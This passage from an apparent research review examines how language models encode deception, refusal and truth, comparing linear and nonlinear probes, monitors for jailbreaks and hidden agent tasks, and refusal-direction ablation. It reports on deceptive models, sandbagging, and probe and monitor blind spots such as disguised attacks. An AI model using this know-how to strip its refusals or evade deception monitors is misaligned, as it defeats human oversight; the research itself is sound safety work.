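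The researchers also trained linear probes on a different activation. They appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No", then used the activation at the final token. They fitted one version on the original training data and another on half of each test set, testing the second on the other half. The table shows AUROC for activations about two-thirds of the way through the model, except in the last row, which averages over that depth and an earlier one.

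| Kind of lie | Linear | Quadratic | Linear, after the question | The same, fitted within the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Concealing the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Average over both depths | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

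Neither the linear nor the quadratic probe beats chance on average. Curvature probably doesn't explain this failure. The last two columns compare linear probes that use the same activations and differ only in their training data. The average is 0.41 when the probe is trained on DolusChat and 0.93 when it is trained on data from each test set. A flat boundary can therefore separate lies from honest answers within each set, but the probe doesn't learn that boundary from DolusChat.

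The probe often ranks honest responses as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its scores would turn an AUROC of 0.13 into 0.87, so the probe has found a property that goes with lying in DolusChat and with honesty in the last test. Moustafa and colleagues call this anti-transfer and suggest that a model denying hazardous knowledge under safety pressure is in the opposite internal state from one telling a direct lie. The probes may instead respond to something other than deception, such as caution about harmful requests.

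The average of 0.93 shows that the classes are linearly separable within a set of lies, but not whether the model has a general representation of deception. A probe fitted within one set can use any feature that happens to separate the two classes there, such as the topic. The quadratic probe's failure also does not rule out a curved representation that spans all the kinds of lie, because a probe trained on one part of a curve may not learn the shape of the rest.

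The ranking also changed with the model. On Gemma-2-27B, the quadratic probe averaged 0.54 and the linear probe 0.49, and most of that difference came from hazardous-knowledge denials. Both averages combine ordinary activations with SAE features, and both are close to chance. Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether such differences were significant.

### Wider probes and more kinds of lies

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (October 2026) had much more success in *Telling FIBS*, with a much larger collection of lies. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They label a transcript false if the model's last reply contains a statement the model believes to be untrue.

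About three-quarters of the transcripts consist of existing material followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply. "Yes" is false after a deceptive answer and "no" is false after an honest one, so the label is the exclusive-or of whether the earlier answer was deceptive and whether the reply is "no". If the four combinations were equally common, a linear probe that could read only those two features would perform at chance.

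Hollinsworth and colleagues compare four probes. The linear probe and the MLP probe, which has a hidden layer of 256 neurons, each read one token at one layer. The researchers train a copy of both probes at each of six layers, and average each probe's scores across the layers when using it as a detector. The other two probes read every token of the last user message and the reply, at all six layers jointly.

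The covariance probe concatenates each token's activations from the six layers and reduces them to 64 numbers. It then computes each number's average over the tokens and the covariance of each pair, which measures how the two vary together. Suppose two of these numbers are (1, 1) and then (−1, −1) in one two-token transcript, and (1, −1) and then (−1, 1) in another. The averages are zero in both transcripts, but the covariance is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. The probe takes a square root of the covariance matrix, extracts 256 bilinear features from it and scores these together with the averages.

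The last is a small transformer with four blocks, each attending first across tokens and then across layers. It makes the fewest assumptions about how the model represents a lie.

The table shows AUROC on held-out FIBS transcripts for Qwen3.5-397B. The linear and MLP figures are averages over the six single-layer copies. The last column shows results on new data from another model, Kimi K3. In this data, an AI agent sometimes pursued a hidden task the user had not requested.

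| Probe | Parameters (Qwen3.5-397B) | Held-out FIBS, Qwen3.5-397B | New data, Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 25 thousand | 0.925 | 0.89 |
| MLP | 6.3 million | 0.956 | 0.94 |
| Covariance | 3.2 million | 0.997 | 0.98 |
| Transformer | 7.3 million | 0.998 | 0.98 |

The linear probes' average of 0.925 is high for labels that mostly follow an exclusive-or pattern. It suggests that, by the last token, the model itself has usually compared the earlier answer with the reply, and that the result can be read from a single direction.

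The linear probe and the MLP read the same activations, so only the comparison between them isolates the effect of nonlinearity. The MLP's AUROC is 0.031 higher. The covariance probe adds another 0.041 with half as many parameters as the MLP copies, so size can't explain its lead. The lead most likely comes from reading more layers and tokens, but the covariance probe also uses a different kind of nonlinearity. Separating the two effects would require a linear probe that reads all six layers and all the tokens. A probe that used only the covariance probe's averages would come close, but Hollinsworth and colleagues do not report that version in their main comparison.

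Tuning also affects the comparison. The training settings were chosen on Qwen3.5-397B and used for every model. With these settings, the MLP scored 0.917 on held-out FIBS transcripts for Kimi K3, below the linear probe's 0.923. With the best settings for Kimi K3, the MLP scored 0.946.

On the new agent data, the four probes were within 0.05 of one another on the larger models except Kimi K3. At a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 1% of honest steps, the covariance probe caught the most hidden-task steps on five of the nine models, the transformer on two, and the MLP and linear probes on one each. On politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, all four probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The wider probes were consistently better at detecting when a hint had made the model give an answer it did not believe.

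The linear probes' results suggest that training data explains the failures in *Beyond Liars' Bench* better than linearity does. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that detection of the agents' hidden tasks improved as they increased the training set from 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts, with no sign of levelling off. More varied training data may not be enough on its own, though. Moustafa and colleagues also trained linear probes on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and the mixture was never the best training data for any test set. The two studies also used different models and tests, and Hollinsworth and colleagues often scored each transcript by the difference between the probe's outputs for "yes" and "no" replies, which cancels any constant effect of the context.

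### Probes in production

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the development of these probes in a study of cyberattack requests. They trained probes on short prompts and tested them on different ones, including prompts of up to a million tokens. The table shows how often several detectors missed attacks and how often they raised false alarms on long harmless prompts. The overall error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

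| Detector | Overall error | Missed, short prompts | Missed, long prompts | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, new disguised attacks | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 6.18% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 8.63% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 0.0% |
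| Attention within short windows | 2.64% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 2.04% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.7% |

The ordinary linear probe misses nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages scores over all tokens, so a few high scores barely change the result. Suppose 10 consecutive tokens out of 100,000 score 5 and the others score −1. The average is −0.9994, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. A probe that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens returns 5.

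The two linear probes score each token in the same way but combine the scores differently. Changing how the scores are combined cuts missed attacks in long prompts from 99% to 2%, but causes many false alarms. The attention probe is nonlinear because it passes each token through an MLP before taking a weighted average, but it still misses 88% of attacks in long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected has the same nonlinear parts but averages only within windows of ten tokens, and it misses 3%. Most of the improvement on long prompts therefore comes from how the probe combines tokens, not from the nonlinear treatment of each one.

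All the probes with acceptable false-alarm rates still have trouble detecting attacks disguised in new ways. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them, only slightly fewer than the ordinary linear probe. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts lowered the overall error to 2.38% but made training 22 times as expensive.

Kramár and colleagues trained every probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run with the best validation score. This selection lowered test error by a mean of 0.8 percentage points and a median of 0.3. In typical runs, the ordinary linear probe and the best design differed by 3.9 points, so initialisation does not explain their ranking. The differences among the top designs were not statistically significant.

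Probes can also reduce the cost of running a stronger monitor. In one setup, the selected probe classifies the clear cases and passes about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues say these findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini.

A probe can read more than one layer of the network and still be linear. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite recent work on production monitoring that concatenates activations from several layers and scores the result linearly.

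## How refusal and truthfulness are encoded

Probe comparisons measure how well a classifier detects a concept but reveal little about how the model represents it. For refusal and truthfulness, researchers have also mapped the directions involved and tested what each one does. When a single direction does not fully account for a concept, the representation may be curved, it may occupy a flat subspace with several dimensions, or the effect of one direction may depend on the state of the rest of the network.

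### One direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions at every layer and several token positions by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. They kept the direction that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects. Adding it to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When the researchers removed the activations' component along the direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests.

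This is good evidence for one flat dimension with a causal role, but not that it is the only one, because the method returns a single direction by design. Comparing harmful with harmless instructions also does not separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply.

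### A zero point away from zero

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that an activation of zero is the wrong reference point for "no refusal". They measure an activation's position along the refusal direction as

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{r\cdot(a-a_0)}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

where $a_0$ is the average activation on harmless prompts and $r$ is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages. The value is 0 at the harmless average and 1 at the harmful one. A function of this kind, a weighted sum plus a constant, is called affine.

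Suppose that harmless prompts average 3 along the direction and harmful prompts average 5, so that $\alpha$ is 0 at the harmless average and 1 at the harmful average. An activation with no component along the direction then has $\alpha = -1.5$, which is far below the harmless average and perhaps outside the range the network normally processes. In one recurrent language model, zeroing the component produced nonsense, while an edit that used the harmless average as its reference point produced coherent text. Ordinary steering adds $r$, which moves a typical harmless prompt from 0 to 1 but a typical harmful one from 1 to 2, so the same vector produces different levels of refusal.

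Linear probes already include a constant, so this result shows one flat dimension with an offset. The offset matters more for methods that treat zero as the origin, such as the tangent-space test by Mackey and colleagues. Across ten models, the affine edit controlled refusal more consistently than ordinary steering, but not completely. Marshall and colleagues ask whether fully erasing refusal would require a nonlinear method. Additional flat dimensions would also explain the incomplete control.

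### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for additional dimensions. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradients to adjust a vector until it controlled refusal while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then searched for sets of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ in which every combination

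$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

also controlled refusal. These combinations form a cone, which in two dimensions is a quarter of the plane. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Larger models seemed to support larger cones, but the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions.

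A cone is weaker evidence that refusal is encoded in several dimensions than it appears. Suppose the rest of the network uses only one direction to determine refusal, halfway between $b_1$ and $b_2$. Adding any combination of the two raises the refusal score, because every combination points partly along that direction. If an activation lies along that direction, removing its $b_1$ component halves the score, which may be enough to change the model's decision. With five perpendicular directions arranged evenly around the one the network uses, removing one of them would lower the score by only a fifth. A single direction could therefore produce a cone whose effect weakens as it gains dimensions.

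The better evidence comes from testing whether the directions are independent. Removing one of two perpendicular directions from an activation leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer. But when Wollschläger and colleagues removed a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference between averages, the second direction became weaker in later layers, and the same happened in reverse. They therefore define a stricter condition called representational independence. Directions $u$ and $v$ satisfy it if, at every layer $l$,

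$$\cos\big(a^{(l)},\,u\big) = \cos\big(a^{(l)}_{\text{without }v},\,u\big)$$

and the same holds with $u$ and $v$ exchanged.

Perpendicular directions can fail to meet this condition even in a purely linear layer, if the layer adds the second coordinate to the first. The failure is therefore not evidence of curvature, nor does it establish an interaction, since a linear layer has neither.

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for directions that met the condition and found several, although later ones had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together affected refusal more, with diminishing returns after the fourth. Removing several average-difference directions from different layers did not increase the effect in this way. This suggests that refusal has several flat dimensions that act through partly separate mechanisms.

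### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, such as those that require a capability or information they lack, or that ask about a human body they don't have. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computes a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Refusals on safety and policy grounds formed one cluster, and refusals due to missing capabilities or information formed another.

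Despite these differences, steering along almost any of the directions had the same effect on how often the models refused. At high strength, Gemma refused 92–100% of the requests it should refuse and 93–100% of the benign ones. Such high refusal rates leave little room for the directions to differ, but Joad and colleagues report that the trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals was also much the same at lower strengths. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which left both refusal rates near their starting point of about 50%.

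The directions mainly changed how the models refused. One led to statements about not being human, another to brief expressions of confusion, and others to moral objections or professional disclaimers.

A simple model accounts for both the different directions and the shared effect. Suppose each category's direction is $d_i = s + u_i$, where the shared part $s$ and the category-specific parts $u_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, in the middle of the typical range. Steering along any of them adds the full shared part, but removing one category's direction from another category's activation takes away only half of it. This fits the finding that removal transferred poorly between categories, while a direction built from all 11 categories had a broad effect.

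Evidence from SAE features supports this. Joad and colleagues found a small core of features active across categories and many others tied to particular topics or styles of refusal. This structure has several flat dimensions, but a single steering vector only controls how much the model refuses.

### Refusal after a chain of thought

In an ordinary chat model, the decision to refuse has to form before the first word of the answer, but a reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, so the decision can form much later. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi tested this in four open reasoning models (*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, 2026 version). For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated up to five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. Refusal varied much less among answers from the same chain than among all answers to the same prompt.

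In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, some outcomes depended almost entirely on the opening sentence, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could consistently lead to opposite decisions. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually.

A single refusal direction still affected all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Removing it also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by a relative 5–30%. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is less cleanly separable from general abilities in these models. The result doesn't establish that the representation of refusal is curved or has additional dimensions, because if the decision depends on text written over hundreds of tokens, a direction averaged over those tokens may work poorly even if each step is linear.

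### Truth and polarity

Refusal also overlaps with truthfulness. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing the average-difference refusal direction lowered scores on the TruthfulQA benchmark in all seven models they compared. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the score fell from 70.8 to 63.3.

Early truth probes often failed on negated sentences. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions, one for truth in general and one whose meaning depends on polarity, that is, on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then approximately

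$$a = \bar a + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\bar a$ is an average activation, $t_G$ is the general truth direction and $t_P$ the polarity-sensitive one. The table assumes that the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can do no better than add the two coordinates.

| Statement | General truth, $\tau$ | Polarity-sensitive, $\tau p$ | Probe trained on affirmative statements |
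|---|---|---|---|
| Rome is the capital of Italy. | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Rome is the capital of Spain. | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Rome is not the capital of Spain. | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rome is not the capital of Italy. | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The probe perfectly separates true from false affirmative statements but cannot separate negated ones. If $t_P$ were twice as long as $t_G$, it would rank false negated statements above true ones. A probe that uses only the general direction $t_G$ classifies all four statements correctly.

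The polarity-sensitive coordinate is a product, like disc colour in OthelloGPT, but it also represents something simple, whether the claim would be true without the "not". Truth is linearly readable once the activation contains both coordinates, so this account describes two flat dimensions. Bürger and colleagues report that a linear classifier based on this account was 93.8% accurate on 52 scenarios in which a model might lie.

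### Dozens of directions for deception

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found many more directions for deception. They had Qwen and DeepSeek models write arguments for correct and incorrect answers, then trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of argument apart. They removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for Qwen 3B and nearly 100 for DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B.

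The number of rounds can exceed the number of deception features. Suppose the average activations for the two kinds of argument differ along a single direction, but noise leads each probe to a direction whose cosine with the remaining difference is 0.2. Each round then shortens the difference by about 2%, leaving 66% of it after 20 rounds and 13% after 100. One direction could therefore produce dozens of successful probes. A concept that lies on a curve through many dimensions would also take many rounds to erase, so the method can't distinguish it from a collection of flat features.

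The models also wrote the false arguments because the researchers asked for them. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture real deception.

If many directions separate honest from deceptive text in one dataset, most may reflect features specific to that dataset. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios and tested it on a model's reports about insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They then restricted the probe to a few principal components of the training activations, chosen in different ways.

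| Components the probe could use | Insider trading report, AUROC | Sandbagging, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 13–15 components chosen using test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 19 components chosen from written descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |

The second row is an upper limit, since a real monitor would have no labels for lies it hasn't encountered yet. For the last row, a language model described what each component seemed to represent and judged whether it would generalise, without using any test data. This helped a lot with insider trading but only a little with sandbagging.

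In both cases, the role-playing data contained enough information for a much better linear probe, but ordinary training gave too much weight to features that did not transfer. The failure can be explained without curvature, although Yoo and Skapars note that their method is entirely linear and that they tested only one model and one training set.

### Labels that cannot identify truth

A truth probe can also fail because its training labels fit more than one concept. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a game in which a model has a secret value of 0 or 1 and should tell it to an ally but give a rival the opposite answer. With allies, the truth and the answer required by the game are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either. Because the two are always opposite with rivals, the probe's AUROC for detecting the truth and its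 AUROC for detecting the required answer must add up to 1 on those trials.

Training by reward taught Gemma 2 9B to deceive rivals every time. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, but a linear probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still linearly readable. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so Jayabahu doesn't attribute the whole gain to separating the labels.

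The effect does not always occur. Two other models gave rivals a constant answer, yet probes trained on their ally trials still scored 0.815 and 0.969. In another test, which used prompts to make Llama 3.1 8B deceive, two probes scored perfectly on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Validating probes on honest answers is therefore not enough to identify which one tracks the truth.

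This may help explain why Moustafa and colleagues found that lie detectors sometimes rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies, though Jayabahu did not test those detectors. The game is also much simpler than real deception. In the main experiments the prompt states the secret value, so the probe may be detecting information copied from the prompt rather than anything the model inferred. When an instructed version of Gemma had to work the value out from a comparison, the value became readable only after layer 16.

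The best probe was again not the best steering vector. At layer 32 of the instructed Gemma model, varying the strength of the ally-trained direction changed the rate of truthful answers from 16% to 93% on rival trials where the value was 1. Varying the strength of the direction trained on both kinds of trial changed the rate only from 37% to 52%.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

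Even a truth direction trained on both honest and inverted answers may not remain reliable in a long conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They appended a yes/no question and one of the two answers to a conversation, then used a linear probe to test whether the model represented that answer as factual.

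In a first test, the user declared an "opposite day" and the model gave a few inverted answers. The probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones, and a similar probe for ethics also reversed. The probe may have been detecting the expected answer instead of the truth, which is the ambiguity Jayabahu describes. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples, labelled with the true answers, to the training data.

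The new probe still reversed on questions related to two longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it made claims about chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Its readings on general science questions stayed mostly stable. The table shows how often the model itself answered correctly.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
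|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The probe's readings thus reversed on the same topics where the model's answers changed. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was adapting to a role. When it played both sides of a debate about its consciousness, the readings swung back and forth with each turn. Replaying a conversation written by another model had much the same effect as a live conversation, but clearly fictional stories had a much smaller effect. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

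The results are consistent with a feature that combines truth with the current role, much as the polarity-sensitive coordinate combines truth with negation. The model could also represent truth along another direction that does not reverse. A probe trained on many conversations might find that direction, but one trained on opposite day alone did not. The study covered only a few conversations. The chakra conversation is clearer evidence than the one about consciousness, because some questions about consciousness have disputed answers.

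Lampinen and colleagues also found that the same steering intervention sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

The position of a lie also affects how well truth probes generalize. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier.

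### Sycophancy, personas and evaluation awareness

The evidence on other safety concepts is thinner. Joad and colleagues cite Rimsky and colleagues (2024), who steered sycophancy and corrigibility with single directions. Yoo and Skapars cite an "assistant axis", a direction associated with assistant-like behaviour, which Lu and colleagues identified in 2026. These results show that one direction can influence a trait, but they don't establish that it captures the whole trait. The sycophancy direction that overlapped equally with flattery and with agreement about facts is ambiguous in the same way as Jayabahu's truth labels.

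Labels would be especially hard to choose for a probe of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Test prompts usually differ from ordinary ones in format and topic, so a probe could separate them perfectly without detecting whether the model represents them as tests. A useful control would keep the prompt's style fixed and change only the evidence that it is a test.

### Arguments for and against near-linearity

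The best argument that safety concepts are close to linear is that simple linear methods have worked across many models, and most of their failures have simple linear explanations. One direction strongly influences refusal in 13 models, and adding more linear dimensions explains much of what it misses. For truth probes, a second direction explains why they failed on negation. Choosing better labels or components recovers truth and deception signals that at first seemed absent. If these concepts were strongly curved, nonlinear probes should outperform linear ones by a large and consistent margin on the same activations, but their advantage on harmful prompts is usually about a point or less.

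However, every repair so far has required researchers to know which context matters and include it in the training data. They had to add negated sentences, rivals or opposite day, and adding opposite day was still not enough for longer conversations. If the direction for truth changes with each new role, a small fixed set of directions may never cover all the inputs of interest, and truth would then be nonlinearly encoded by this reference's test. Deception may also have no direction of its own if a model stores its belief and its answer but not the mismatch between them.

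The conversation results are currently the best candidate for such a failure. Testing this would require training linear and nonlinear probes on the same large set of conversations, then comparing them on roles absent from the training data. If only the nonlinear probe worked on those roles, that would be evidence against a fixed linear code, although the probe, rather than the model, might be combining truth and role.

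### What linear tools tend to find

Linear explanations seem to succeed partly because of the methods used to find them. Subtracting two averages gives a direction whatever the shape of the data. Repeated projection gives a list of directions, and a sparse autoencoder describes activations as sums of directions. Even the search for cones can find only regions made of straight rays, and Wollschläger and colleagues say that other regions controlling refusal may remain undiscovered.

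Binary labels make curvature harder to detect. Suppose the activations for honest statements are at one end of a half circle, those for lies are at the other, and those for misleading half-truths are along the arc between them. If a dataset contains only honest statements and lies, a linear probe separates the two classes perfectly, and adding the difference between their averages moves an activation from one end to the other. Both methods work even though the representation is curved. Detecting the curve would require graded examples, such as statements ranging from accurate to slightly misleading to false, but most datasets on refusal and deception use only two labels.
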